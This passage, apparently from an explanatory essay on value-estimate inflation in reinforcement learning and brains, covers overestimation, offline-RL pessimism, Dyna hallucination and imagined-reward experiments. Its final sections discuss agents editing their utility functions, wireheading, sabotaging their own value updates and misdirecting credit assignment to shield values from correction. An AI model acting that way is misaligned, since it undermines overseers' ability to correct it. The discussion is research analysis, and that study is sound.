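| Humanoid with hands, on a slide | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

In the harder tasks, the estimates did not approach the true values as training continued. Lin and colleagues argue that randomness in the planner's choices, which should occasionally expose an overrated action, isn't enough to correct the estimates, because each round of training can widen the gap between the planner and the actor. Their proof gives only an upper limit on that gap, and they acknowledge that the limit is loose, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the theorem.

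Their remedy, which adds fewer than ten lines of code, trains the actor to favour the actions the planner took. The critic then has data about the actions it uses in its targets. This greatly reduced the overestimates in all four tasks. The average final score more than doubled on a set of humanoid movement tasks but improved only slightly on seven other difficult tasks. Training the actor simply to copy the planner worked nearly as well. Copying does little harm here because the planner usually chooses better actions than the actor.

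### Pessimism and its price

When the agent cannot gather more data, designers can only change how the learner handles gaps in the data it has. They can, for example, compute targets using only recorded actions. In the jumping example, the target for staying is then 0.9 times the current estimate for staying, so repeated updates shrink that estimate to 0. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, when values are stored in a table and the environment is deterministic, this form of Q-learning does at least as well as the policy that produced the data, starting from any recorded state.

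Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead allow all actions but lower the estimates for those the learner favours more than the data do. Let π(a) be the probability that the learner's policy takes action a in some state, β(a) the share of records from that state in which the action appears, and c the strength of the penalty. In a table, each estimate then settles at

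Q(a) = target − c[π(a)/β(a) − 1]

Suppose jumping appears in 10% of the records, the policy jumps 90% of the time, and c = 0.5. The estimate for jumping is 4 below its target, and the estimate for staying is about 0.44 above. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimates are about 3.6 below their targets. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough c, the policy's average estimate is very likely to be no higher than its true value. Individual estimates can still be too high for actions that are common in the records.

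The formula fails when an action never appears, because it divides by β(a), which is then 0. But the version of the method that performed well in most of the paper's tests doesn't require the learner to calculate this ratio. In the original jumping example, that version would keep lowering the estimate for jumping, more and more slowly, and the estimate for staying would fall toward 0.

The table gives the average predicted value minus the policy's actual return for three datasets from the hopping robot. The other columns use the lowest of several critics' estimates, as SAC does.

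| Dataset | Conservative Q-learning | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately skilled and expert | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,000 |
| Mixed | −11 | 15 million | 2,500 |
| Moderately skilled | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

Even the lowest of 20 estimates was too high by thousands, probably because the critics were all missing the same data and extrapolated in similar ways. Taking the lowest estimate helps only where the critics' errors differ.

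Pessimism can make a learner miss a good action that the data doesn't cover. If jumping really gave a reward of 20, the records of staying would look the same, but a learner that lowered its estimate for jumping would never discover the reward. No rule that learns from those records alone can be right both when jumping gives 20 and when it doesn't.

The penalty is also largest when the learner's policy differs most from the recorded behaviour, which is a problem if that behaviour was poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots, and conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random data rose. Some of that decline may be due to having fewer expert examples.

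A maze experiment by Yue and colleagues isolates this drawback better. They varied how strongly a learner had to imitate recorded behaviour that was far from ideal. With weak imitation, the learner did fairly well at first, then its estimates diverged and its score fell to zero. With an imitation term 20 times as strong, the estimates stayed under control, but the learner never got out of the maze. Weak imitation combined with layer normalisation avoided both failures. Some of the pessimism in these methods therefore compensates for how networks extrapolate, and better networks can reduce the need for it.

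### Long chains of estimates

Even complete data would not guarantee accurate values. Like the DisCor experiments, which used complete data, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found large errors in learners whose data covered the whole task evenly. The task was a combination lock with 512 states in a row. A learner that used one step of recorded reward before relying on its own estimate accumulated much larger errors than one that used several steps. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little or not at all. The paper measured the size of the errors, counting underestimates as well as inflation.

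Using more recorded reward before each estimate shortens the chain through which errors can build up. Many methods go further and train on short segments of experience instead of whole episodes. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that training on short segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data and no randomness. For example, suppose two routes give no reward for ten steps, and then one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. A learner that scores each route only by the rewards in its first five steps gives both a score of 0, even though the dataset contains the later reward that distinguishes them.

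## Can imagined experience stand in for reward?

A learner can fill the gaps in its records with a model of the world, a learned rule that predicts the next state and reward for any state and action. Sutton's 1990 Dyna design does this. After each real step, a Dyna agent makes an ordinary Q-learning update and uses the step to improve its model. It then picks a state it has visited before, uses the model to predict the result of an action there, and makes another Q-learning update on that prediction. It can repeat this many times between real steps, so it needs less real experience.

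In a small world without randomness, the model can be a table of what happened after each action, so the imagined steps just repeat real ones. In larger worlds the model has to generalise, so the agent may train on imagined events that could never happen.

### A room that doesn't exist

Suppose the corridor agent can also try to walk backward. The first room has a wall behind it, so an attempt there leaves the agent in place with no reward. The true value of the attempt is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, because the agent can still walk out afterwards. But the model is a neural network that has learned from the other rooms that walking backward moves the agent back one room, so it predicts a "room zero" behind the wall. The agent's estimate for room zero is still its starting value of 5.

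Each imagined step into room zero has a target of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Each real attempt has a target of 0.9 times the highest estimate in the first room. If real and imagined updates alternate, the estimate W for walking backward settles where

W = ½(0.9W + 4.5)

This gives W = 4.09, far above the 0.81 for walking forward, so a greedy agent walks into the wall forever. Even with one imagined update for every ten real ones, W settles at 2.25.

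Corrective feedback doesn't remove this inflation. The agent keeps acting on the wrong estimate and training on the result, but the error comes from room zero, which it can never visit. Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020), in *Hallucinating Value*, proposed that updating real states toward imagined ones can ruin an agent's choices in this way. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, extended the work and pointed out that reachable but rarely visited states cause the same problem, because their estimates are nearly untrained.

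The inflation would end if the model improved, which could happen here because the agent keeps collecting evidence about the wall. It would also end if the model generated imagined steps forward out of room zero. The target for room zero would then be 0.9 times the first room's highest estimate, and both inflated estimates would shrink. The inflation lasts only if the model keeps predicting room zero and no update lowers room zero's estimate.

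Imagined rewards are harder to get rid of. Suppose the model correctly predicts that the agent stays in the first room but wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for walking into the wall. If half the updates are imagined, the average reward in the training data is 0.5, and the estimate settles at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Further updates don't lower it, because 5 is the correct value for that mixture of real and imagined experience.

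### Updating backward from real states

Aminmansour and colleagues compare four kinds of Dyna. The agent can use a successor model, which predicts what comes next, or a predecessor model, which predicts what came before. With either model, it can train on one imagined step at a time or on the total reward over several steps.

With a successor model and one-step updates, the agent moves each state's estimate toward the estimate for the imagined state that follows. This can spread a false value, but can also lower it if the imagined path leads back to a real state. With multi-step updates, the agent changes only the estimate for the real state where the path began, so the imagined states keep their starting estimates.

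A predecessor model reverses the direction of the update, so the real room's estimate changes the imagined room's. If the agent is in the first room, the model might generate room zero as the previous room. The target for room zero is then 0.9 × 0.81, and with α = 0.5 its estimate drops from 5 to about 2.86. But if the model then takes another step backward, it may generate the first room as the one before room zero. A one-step update would move the first room's estimate toward room zero's, and the original problem would return.

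The proposed remedy, Multi-step Predecessor Dyna, avoids this by always ending the target at the real state where the backward path began. For an imagined state n steps before a real state s, the target is

r₁ + γr₂ + ... + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(s)

where r₁ to rₙ are the imagined rewards. No imagined state's estimate appears in the target. But the imagined rewards do, so the method offers no protection against a model that invents rewards.

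Both papers tested these methods in BorderWorld, a grid surrounded by cells the agent can't enter, with a reward of 1 at a goal in the centre. The experimenters deliberately gave the model a flaw that produced imagined steps into the border, and they set the initial value estimates high. They also tested a predecessor method that takes only one step backward, so it never updates a real state toward an imagined one.

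The 2024 paper then used three standard tasks: catching falling objects (Catcher), crossing a grid with puddles (Puddleworld) and balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole). Here the experimenters added no flaw. They trained a neural-network model on 100,000 recorded steps and then held it fixed. The table compares each method's performance with that of Q-learning without a model.

| Method | Updates real states toward imagined ones | BorderWorld | Catcher | Puddleworld | CartPole |
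|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step successor | Yes | Worse | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Multi-step successor | Yes | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| One-step predecessor | Yes | Worse | Worse | Worse | Better |
| One-step predecessor, one step only | No | Better | Better | Worse | Better |
| Multi-step predecessor | No | Better | Better | Better | Better |

BorderWorld gives the clearest evidence of inflation. After 100,000 steps, the three failing methods still had high estimates for real cells next to the border, and their agents headed there instead of toward the goal. Plain Q-learning did not fail this way, so the imagined updates must have caused the failure. In the two failing one-step methods, the border cells' own estimates had started to fall, so the inflation in those methods might eventually have faded.

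The standard tasks are harder to interpret because the experimenters measured scores and the starting estimates were random, so the values of imagined states could be too low as well as too high. The CartPole results also contradict a simple version of the hypothesis, since two methods that train on imagined states' values beat Q-learning. In Puddleworld, the method that stops after one backward step avoided those values but still did badly, probably because it spread reward information too slowly. Part of the multi-step method's advantage may therefore come from spreading that information faster.

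Letting the model keep learning didn't reliably solve the problem. In the 2020 experiments, where the model learned during the task, all three methods that update toward imagined states did worse than Q-learning on all three tasks. When Aminmansour and colleagues updated a pretrained model every 32 steps, the multi-step predecessor method still did best in Catcher and Puddleworld, but the methods' results became more similar in CartPole. They also note that learning can fix the model only where the agent goes. A falsely high estimate draws the agent to the place where the model is wrong, but a falsely low one keeps it away, so pessimistic errors may last longer, as with the slot machine.

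A predecessor model can become out of date whenever the policy changes, even if the world stays the same, because several states can lead to the same next state and how often each one does so depends on the agent's behaviour. The experiments with fixed models partly avoided this problem by collecting all the model's data under one policy.

### Other limits on imagination

Other designs limit how much imagined states can affect the estimates. Aminmansour and colleagues describe agents that cut an imagined path short when the model becomes uncertain, and agents that give uncertain updates less weight. Either method would help in the corridor if the model's uncertainty about room zero were high, but it may be low if the network has generalised from the other rooms.

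World-model agents such as those developed by Hafner and colleagues predict compact learned representations instead of raw observations. This can reduce the errors that build up when a model runs on its own output. But better accuracy alone may not be enough. Holland, Talvitie and Bowling found in 2018 that even a model trained specifically to limit accumulating errors eventually produced imagined paths that harmed learning.

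In 2019, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides suggested using forward models only to choose the next action, not to train value estimates. This keeps imagined states out of the training targets, but the estimates can still be inflated for other reasons. For example, in the planning agent that Lin and colleagues studied in 2025, the critic's targets relied on actions the agent rarely took.

### Imagined meetings with real people

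People can also learn from events they only imagine. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025) asked participants to list 90 people they knew and rate how much they liked the last 30, who tended to be more neutral acquaintances. For each participant, the researchers chose six people with middling ratings and assigned two to a high-reward condition and two to a low-reward condition. The other two served as a baseline and didn't appear in the task.

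Each participant completed 96 trials in a brain scanner. On each trial, they chose between a high-reward and a low-reward acquaintance, trying to pick the one who would bring a more pleasant imagined experience. A sentence then described a scene with that person, and the participant imagined it for eight seconds and rated its pleasantness. The acquaintance might wish them a happy birthday in a pleasant scene, or return their bicycle broken in an unpleasant one. High-reward people appeared in pleasant scenes 80% of the time and low-reward people 30% of the time. The analysis included 49 participants and excluded one who fell asleep in the scanner.

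Participants came to choose the high-reward people more often than chance. Their liking for these people also increased after the task, relative to the change for the baseline people, while their liking for the low-reward people didn't change significantly. Participants who chose high-reward people more often tended to show a larger difference between the two changes in liking (correlation of 0.40).

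Dabas and colleagues fitted the choices with the Rescorla–Wagner model, which is TD learning without a next state:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the estimate for the chosen person, starting at 0.5, and r is 1 for a scene rated pleasant and 0 otherwise. This model fitted best for 32 participants. A model with only a tendency to repeat earlier choices fitted best for 11, and a model combining the two fitted best for 6. Nobody's choices were fitted best by the model with no learning or by the one that stayed with a choice after a pleasant scene and switched after an unpleasant one.

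Habit may still have played a part. The combined model fitted the choices better than Rescorla–Wagner before the comparison penalised models for each adjustable setting, of which the combined model had two more. After the penalty, the average scores were close (64.5 against 62.2, where lower is better). But a habit of repeating choices couldn't directly explain the change in liking.

The model's prediction errors also tracked activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to prediction errors from real rewards. A signal lasting the whole eight seconds fitted this activity better than a brief one, which suggests that imagining the scene contributed to it, not just reading the sentence. When prediction errors were larger, the region was more closely coupled with the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which carried information about the individual people and their estimated value. But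 brain imaging can't show that dopamine produced the signal.

The preference during the task was probably not inflated. The reward there was the pleasantness of the imagined scene, and the high-reward people were paired with pleasant scenes more often, so a participant who learned values of about 0.8 and 0.3 would have been right. The change in liking is more relevant because it concerned the real acquaintances, who had done nothing to cause it.

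Participants had no chance to encounter evidence against their new liking. They rated everyone again right after leaving the scanner, and Dabas and colleagues report no later test or real meeting with the people being rated. The experimenters wrote the scenes, and a computer selected them at random. The experiment therefore shows that surprising imagined events can change how much people like someone, but not that people can raise their own estimates by choosing what to imagine.

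Repetition could explain part of the effect. Dabas and colleagues mention earlier evidence that imagining something repeatedly can make people like it more, whether or not the scenes are pleasant. Participants chose the high-reward people more often, so they also imagined them more often. Comparing them with the baseline people can't control for this, because participants didn't imagine the baseline people during the task. Repetition might also explain why liking for the low-reward people didn't fall, although those scenes were also less vivid and not always unpleasant.

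Whether such a preference could last depends on how real and imagined events mix. Suppose a person's real meetings with an acquaintance average 0.5 in value, but for each real meeting the person imagines four that average 0.8. With equal learning rates, the estimate settles around (0.5 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 0.74. It stays too high only if the person keeps imagining meetings and the scenes don't become more realistic with experience. If the person stops, real meetings bring the estimate back toward 0.5. Dabas and colleagues raise the opposite concern about mood disorders, in which people may keep imagining bad outcomes that nothing corrects.

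### Dopamine and imagined holidays

Changing people's brain chemistry while they imagine an event can also change how much they expect to enjoy it. In *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans*, Sharot, Shiner and colleagues (2009) asked 61 volunteers to rate how happy they would be on holiday in each of 80 places. Everyone took a placebo and imagined holidays in half the places. Then 29 took L-DOPA, a drug that increases dopamine activity, while the other 32 took a second placebo, and everyone imagined holidays in the remaining places.

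The next day, after the drug had left the body, participants chose between pairs of places and rated all the places again. In most pairs, they had originally rated the two places equally. In the drug group, ratings rose more for places imagined under L-DOPA than for those imagined under placebo. The second placebo had no such effect in the other group. People whose ratings rose more for the places they had imagined under L-DOPA also tended to choose those places more often, with a correlation of 0.5.

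The drug didn't make participants feel happier while they were imagining, so the higher ratings probably don't just reflect a better mood. Sharot and colleagues suggest that L-DOPA may have strengthened learning from the imagined pleasure, but they acknowledge other explanations, such as a stronger memory of pleasant associations. The effect lasted a day, longer than the period tested in the study of imagined acquaintances. But the choices were hypothetical, so participants never compared their higher expectations with a real holiday. The boost also came from a drug rather than the participants' own efforts.

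### Mice that raise their own dopamine

In *Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward*, Foo, Lozada and colleagues (2021) tested whether mice could learn to raise their own dopamine. They implanted the sensory cortex with cells whose fluorescence changed when dopamine rose. In untrained mice, dopamine rose briefly about once every 140 seconds, without any reward or outside cue.

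During training, a mouse received a drop of sugar water whenever its dopamine passed a threshold. Each success raised the threshold, which then slowly dropped until the next success. Nine mice trained for an hour a day. Little changed on the first day, but on the second their background dopamine level rose, and their brief dopamine rises became larger and more frequent. These brief rises began about 5 seconds before the mice licked for sugar, whereas in untrained mice they began about 11 seconds after licking.

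Three other mice received sugar at random times and showed no such increase. This suggests that sugar alone didn't cause the increase, though three mice is a small sample. When Foo and colleagues stopped giving sugar to the trained mice, the increase disappeared. It came back in the three mice they later rewarded again.

The mice therefore learned to influence a dopamine signal, but they seem to have done it for the sugar. If higher dopamine in this part of the cortex had been rewarding enough on its own, they should have kept raising it after the sugar stopped. The experiment didn't measure value estimates, so it can't show that the mice expected more than they received.

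Dopamine elsewhere in the brain can reinforce behaviour without food. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a review, describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated dopamine fibres in the dorsolateral striatum whenever a freely moving mouse made a particular movement. The mice made that movement more often, even after the stimulation ended. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* reports that natural dopamine fluctuations in the same region also influence which movements mice make. The paper models the mice as Q-learners that treat dopamine as their reward.

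A good fit between that model and the mice's behaviour wouldn't show that mice seek dopamine for its own sake. An actor trained on TD errors also repeats whatever came before a positive error, without representing or wanting the error. More frequent movements are a change in the actor, which can happen without inflated estimates in the critic.

### Inferred values and dopamine ramps

Brains may also use a model to train their value estimates during real behaviour. As a rat or mouse approaches a familiar reward, dopamine in its ventral striatum often rises steadily (a ramp). The ramp is puzzling if dopamine encodes the TD error, because a well-trained animal should have few errors left.

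Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, propose that two systems estimate value. One stores cached values and updates them slowly by TD learning. The other quickly infers values from a model, using the reward at the goal and the distance to it. If V_C is the cached value, V_M the inferred value and k the weight on the inferred value, the TD error is

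δ = r + γ[kV_M(s′) + (1 − k)V_C(s′)] − V_C(s)

The target includes the inferred value, but the prediction that the animal compares with the target does not. The reasoning is that the target should use the best information available, and the prediction should be the number that needs correcting.

Suppose the inferred values in the corridor are already correct, the cached values are all 0, and k = 0.5. The table shows the TD errors on the next walk.

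| Step | Plain TD | Inferred values in the target only | Inferred values in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First room to second | 0 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Second room to third | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Out of the door | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If inferred values are used only in the target, the errors are larger closer to the reward, and all three cached values start to update at once. If inferred values are also used in the estimate subtracted from the target, they cancel in the first two rooms and halve the error at the door. In Priestley and Akam's simulations, this second version learned more slowly than plain TD.

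The model fits two findings that plain TD does not easily explain. Krausz and colleagues found in 2023 that a reward or a missed reward at a goal changed the ramp on the animal's next approach, even when it took a different route. Guru and colleagues found in 2020 that ramps faded with long training and returned when the rewards changed. In the model, the cached values slowly approach the inferred ones, and the ramp disappears when the two match. With the cached learning rate of 0.01 used in many of the simulations, the third room's error would take 69 walks to halve, so a ramp could last long after the animal had learned the route.

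These simulations reproduce existing results and don't include new animal experiments. One reviewer of the paper suggested that plain TD might also explain the fading ramps, and another noted that some earlier studies had found ramps that seemed to persist. Priestley and Akam predict that blocking the pathway from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons should abolish the ramps. Testing this could distinguish their account from others.

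If the inferred values are correct, the model implies no lasting inflation. Errors in the cached values then follow the earlier correction rule, with γ(1 − k) in place of γ, so they shrink faster than usual. The ramp is a temporary sign that the cached values are still too low.

Inflation lasts only if the inferred values stay wrong. An inflated estimate of the reward at the goal wouldn't last, because the model corrects it after every visit, removing half the remaining error in most simulations. But the simulations treat distances as known and never correct them. With γ = 0.9, if the animal always judged the goal one step closer than it was, its inferred values would be about 11% too high. In a long corridor, the cached values far from the goal would also end up about 11% too high.

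A third reviewer objected that the brain may be unable to give the cached value less weight in the target than in the prediction, which the formula requires. Recent evidence suggests that both cached values come from the same striatal signal, separated by a delay. The inferred value would then be added on top, which the reviewer compared to a positive bias. If the objection is correct, inflation would last even when the inferred values are right.

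With k = 0.5, the target in the corridor would become r + 0.9V_C(s′) + 0.45V_M(s′). The third room's cached value would still settle at 1, because the walk ends there, but the second room's would settle at 1.35 instead of 0.9, and the first room's at 1.62 instead of 0.81. Further walks wouldn't correct these two errors. The reviewer wasn't sure the problem was fatal, since the inferred values might also enter the prediction to some extent. Ramps alone couldn't answer the question, because the average TD error falls to zero once the cached values stop changing, whether those values are correct or double what they should be.

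## Would a capable agent choose to inflate its own value estimates?

Most of the inflation described so far did not require the agent to plan it. But a capable agent might understand that it has value estimates and find a way to change them. If it could edit its own memory, for example, it could set its value estimate for the first room of the corridor to 10. Whether it would want to depends on how it compares the future if it makes that edit with the future if it doesn't.

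### Three ways to judge an edited future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice formally. The agent has a utility function, u, which gives each history (everything the agent has done and observed so far) a score between 0 and 1. An ordinary reinforcement learner is the special case in which the score is the latest reward. At each step t, the agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses u_{t+1}, the utility function it will have at the next step, which can be the same as its current one. The agent calculates its value estimates from its utility function and its beliefs, so it can raise those estimates by changing its utility function.

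The paper defines three agents that calculate an action's value in different ways. Let h_t be the history after step t, and E the average over what the agent expects to happen.

- **Hedonistic:** E[u_{t+1}(h_t) + γu_{t+2}(h_{t+1}) + γ²u_{t+3}(h_{t+2}) + ...]. The agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- **Ignorant:** E[u_t(h_t) + γu_t(h_{t+1}) + γ²u_t(h_{t+2}) + ...]. The agent scores every step with its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
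- **Realistic:** the same sum as for the ignorant agent, except that the agent correctly predicts that its edited self will choose the later actions.

Suppose each agent is in the first room of the corridor, with γ = 0.9. Its utility function gives 1 for leaving by the door and 0 for everything else, but the agent can replace this function with one that always gives 1.

| Agent | Value of walking out unedited | Value of making the edit |
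|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.81 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Realistic | 0.81 | At most 0.81 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit. Its new value of 10 is inflated by at least 9.19 relative to the reward at the door, and no reward can correct it because the new function ignores reward. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to walk out either way. The realistic agent foresees that its edited self would have no reason to leave. If that self stayed in the first room forever, the edit would be worth 0 by the agent's current standards.

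Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. Always scoring 1 is optimal for a hedonistic agent, because no total can exceed 1/(1 − γ). An ignorant agent may or may not edit itself, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version also chooses optimally by the original utility function. To see why, suppose an edited version would act badly after some observation. The agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, so the edit lowers the expected total, and an optimal agent would not make it. It can still make harmless edits, such as speeding up its code.

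Everitt and colleagues concede that realistic agents perform well almost by definition. Their theorem is still useful because it shows that an agent gains from raising its own scores only if it judges the future by the raised scores.

In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1. The hedonistic agent uses the bug, but the realistic agent doesn't, because its future self would stop trying to win. The proof doesn't cover reward tampering, such as altering the chess program to report wins.

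The same reasoning applies to editing a single value estimate. If a realistic agent writes a 10 into its entry for the first room and then walks to the second, going back will look worth 9 and going forward 0.9. It will then turn back and reach the exit later than it would have otherwise. That is worse by the agent's present standards, so it doesn't make the edit.

Everitt and colleagues associate the hedonistic motive with reinforcement learning in general, which seems too broad. A planner such as TD-MPC2 scores imagined futures with its current critic, and its model doesn't predict how that critic will change. This makes it closer to the ignorant agent, which has no reason to raise its estimates but may damage them because it can't foresee how its actions will affect them.

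### When the agent is only nearly rational

The proof for realistic agents assumes that they always take the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes this assumption by considering ε-optimisers, which may take any action whose value is within ε of the best.

Suppose ε is 0.01, γ is 0.9, and an edit does no harm for 66 steps but then makes the agent useless. The loss at that point is as much as 10, the highest possible value. Discounted to the present, it is at most 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, which is less than ε, so the agent may accept the edit. In general, the loss after t steps can be as large as the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ). This limit grows exponentially with t until it reaches 1/(1 − γ).

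Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this model. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, then with a discount factor of 0.9 it can lose at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues also find that the losses from slightly wrong beliefs and discount factors have limits that don't grow with time. Such an agent rejects any edit that looks worse according to its nearly correct knowledge.

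These are worst cases for an agent with unlimited power to edit itself and no human to correct it. They also concern how much value the agent loses, not whether its estimates rise or fall. A careless edit could as easily leave them too low as too high, so the result gives reason to expect drift but not inflation in particular.

Everitt and colleagues point out another weakness of realistic agents. Exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. Like the greedy agent at the slot machine, it would then be left with mostly pessimistic errors.

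### A planner and the process that rewrites its values

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, who proposed the long-term predictor, starts from a planner that can't read its own utility function. The planner has learned a model of the world and a value function. It learns about reward only by receiving it, and can't look up what reward an imagined event would bring.

Byrnes compares this system to an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. The desires are the value estimates, and the demon is the TD update rule. If the agent values an event at 10 and the event brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the value of whatever the agent was thinking about. The demon follows simple rules and doesn't understand the world.

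The planner therefore pursues whatever its estimates favour, which need not be reward. Suppose a child learns that eating candy predicts a reward, and later learns that some brain signals predict it equally well. The child already expects the reward from the candy, so no prediction error remains to make the brain signals attractive. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers". He thinks an agent might still come to want reward for its own sake, but probably as one desire among many.

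An agent can seek reward without inflating its value estimates. *The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, last revised January 2026) points out that hacking the reward signal would look very attractive to an agent with perfectly accurate estimates. An agent that judges the plan to be bad is underestimating the reward it would bring.

A planner that understands its own design may also want to protect, help or sabotage the demon. Byrnes expects sabotage by default, because an agent whose desires change is less likely to fulfil its present ones. Similarly, he says he wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children.

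This applies the realistic agent's reasoning to learning. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a Q-learner follows one fixed rule for turning experience into actions. An agent that judges the future by its present values has no motive to raise an estimate, but it can have a motive to keep one that is already too high.

A capable agent's choice would depend on what it takes the estimate to be. Suppose it values a project at 5, and further experience would lower this to 1. If it treats the 5 as a forecast of reward, it should welcome the correction, which would let it switch to something better. If it cares about the project for its own sake, the correction could later make it abandon something it now values at 5. To inflate the estimate durably, the agent would have to shield it from correction while still learning about everything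 else, because blocking all learning wouldn't count.

### Causing a credit-assignment error on purpose

Byrnes describes a way for an agent to influence its own value updates without changing any code. Credit assignment is the part of an update that attributes a result to particular thoughts or events, and it depends on what the agent believes caused the result. For example, if Tessa punches Byrnes in the stomach and he mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, he will feel uneasy around Jessa. He suggests that an agent that understood this process could deliberately cause such errors by controlling what it thinks about.

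The agent's motive would come from a preference about its own preferences. For example, it might value obeying the law but dislike having that value, and so try to weaken it. Byrnes thinks such conflicts won't arise automatically. An agent that wants to obey the law will usually also want to keep wanting to, because that leads it to obey the law more. He thinks that when people do have such conflicts, pride or shame about how others see them is almost always involved.

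An agent could try to protect an inflated estimate by thinking about something else when a bad result arrives. Suppose it values a plan at 5, the plan will turn out to be worth 1, α = 0.5, and discounting is negligible over such a short time. If the agent is thinking about the plan when the result arrives, the plan's estimate falls to 3. If it first switches to another thought that it also values at 5, the switch produces no TD error, and the result lowers that thought's estimate to 3 instead. But this works only once. The next time, switching from the plan to that thought produces an error of 3 − 5 = −2, which lowers the plan's estimate to 4. To protect the plan indefinitely, the agent would need a new distraction each time, or a way to change the subject without causing any update. The brain may have such a way, if Byrnes is right that it briefly stops learning when an unrelated thought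 interrupts.

The agent would therefore have to know which of its thoughts an update will change and when the result will arrive. It would also have to control its attention at that moment, and keep wanting to do so. Byrnes expects that an agent early in training would be too incompetent for this, and doubts that anyone could make it impossible for a highly intelligent one. He offers an argument and reports no experiment in which an agent did it. Human superstitions show that credit assignment can go wrong, but not that anyone can misdirect it at will. The agent he describes also wants to keep or change particular values, which it could do by lowering an estimate as well as by keeping one from falling.

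### Why nobody keeps reopening an empty wallet

Wishful thinking is the everyday version of this problem. In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes notes that people don't spend all day opening their wallets in the hope of finding them full of cash. He argues that this is because the brain trains its model of the world to predict sensory input, not to produce reward. Seeing an empty wallet therefore corrects the belief that it is full, even when the person hoped to find cash.

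But what people want does affect where they choose to look, what they read and whom they talk to. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can't just decide to, but they can search for news about violent socialists, read the first 50 stories, and avoid thinking about how they found them. Ordinary learning then produces a sincere belief.

The size of the error depends on how selective the person is. Suppose an investment succeeds half the time, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0. If its owner looks at every success but only a quarter of the failures, four out of five results they see are successes, so their estimate settles around 0.8 instead of 0.5. The estimate stays too high as long as the habit lasts, even though the owner learns correctly from everything they see. But to be this selective, they need a hint of the result before they look, such as a headline, and a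 careful learner would treat the hint as evidence too.

Desire can also steer thinking without any new evidence. Byrnes argues that people find it easy to think of ways to open a coconut they want to eat, because the pleasant goal keeps them searching. Thinking of ways their own design might fail is unpleasant from the start, so they tend to stop early. He makes an exception for anxious rumination, as when a parent whose child is late home keeps imagining disasters without wanting any of them. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, like the attention an itch draws.

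People are less prone to motivated reasoning when being wrong would hurt them directly. Most people don't deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. A false political belief rarely harms the believer directly, so motivated reasoning is more common in politics. Byrnes expects any capable AI that directs its own thinking and learning to be somewhat prone to it, but he also expects a sufficiently smart one to learn habits that counteract it.

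Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gives a similar account in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. If someone visits a place with lions and gets mauled, the brain should make such trips less likely. But if it trained vision in the same way, people would learn not to see lions, because seeing one is unpleasant. Alexander infers that reinforcement shapes behaviour but mostly leaves perception alone. Some activities fall in between, such as opening a budgeting program to check for unpaid taxes, which is an action taken to find something out. If the answer is unpleasant, reinforcement can teach the person not to check.

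Alexander goes further than Byrnes and speculates that reinforcement may also affect how much a person updates on each unwelcome fact. This would resemble the optimistic learner's lower learning rate for bad surprises, and it could keep an estimate too high even when the person looks at all the evidence.

*Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* collects the main objections. One commenter, Fox, replied that reinforcement learning compares actions given the current situation. Once a lion is there, seeing it and running away is better than not seeing it, so reward could in principle train accurate vision. On this view, people leave tax letters unopened because the pain of opening them outweighs the gain they expect. Another commenter, KJZ, attributed the difference between the two cases to timing. Failing to see a lion has consequences within seconds,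 while the consequences of unpaid taxes may take years to arrive.

Alexander answered the argument about consequences with a thought experiment in which he checks the price of Bitcoin every day, feels good when the arrow is green and bad when it is red, and dies before he ever sells. He would never be punished for misreading the arrow, yet he wouldn't start to see red arrows as green. He allows that vision might be protected in another way, since a change that made red arrows look green might spoil the rest of his sight. Another commenter suggested that the brain rewards visual attention for noticing anything scary or exciting, so spotting a lion counts as a success for that system.

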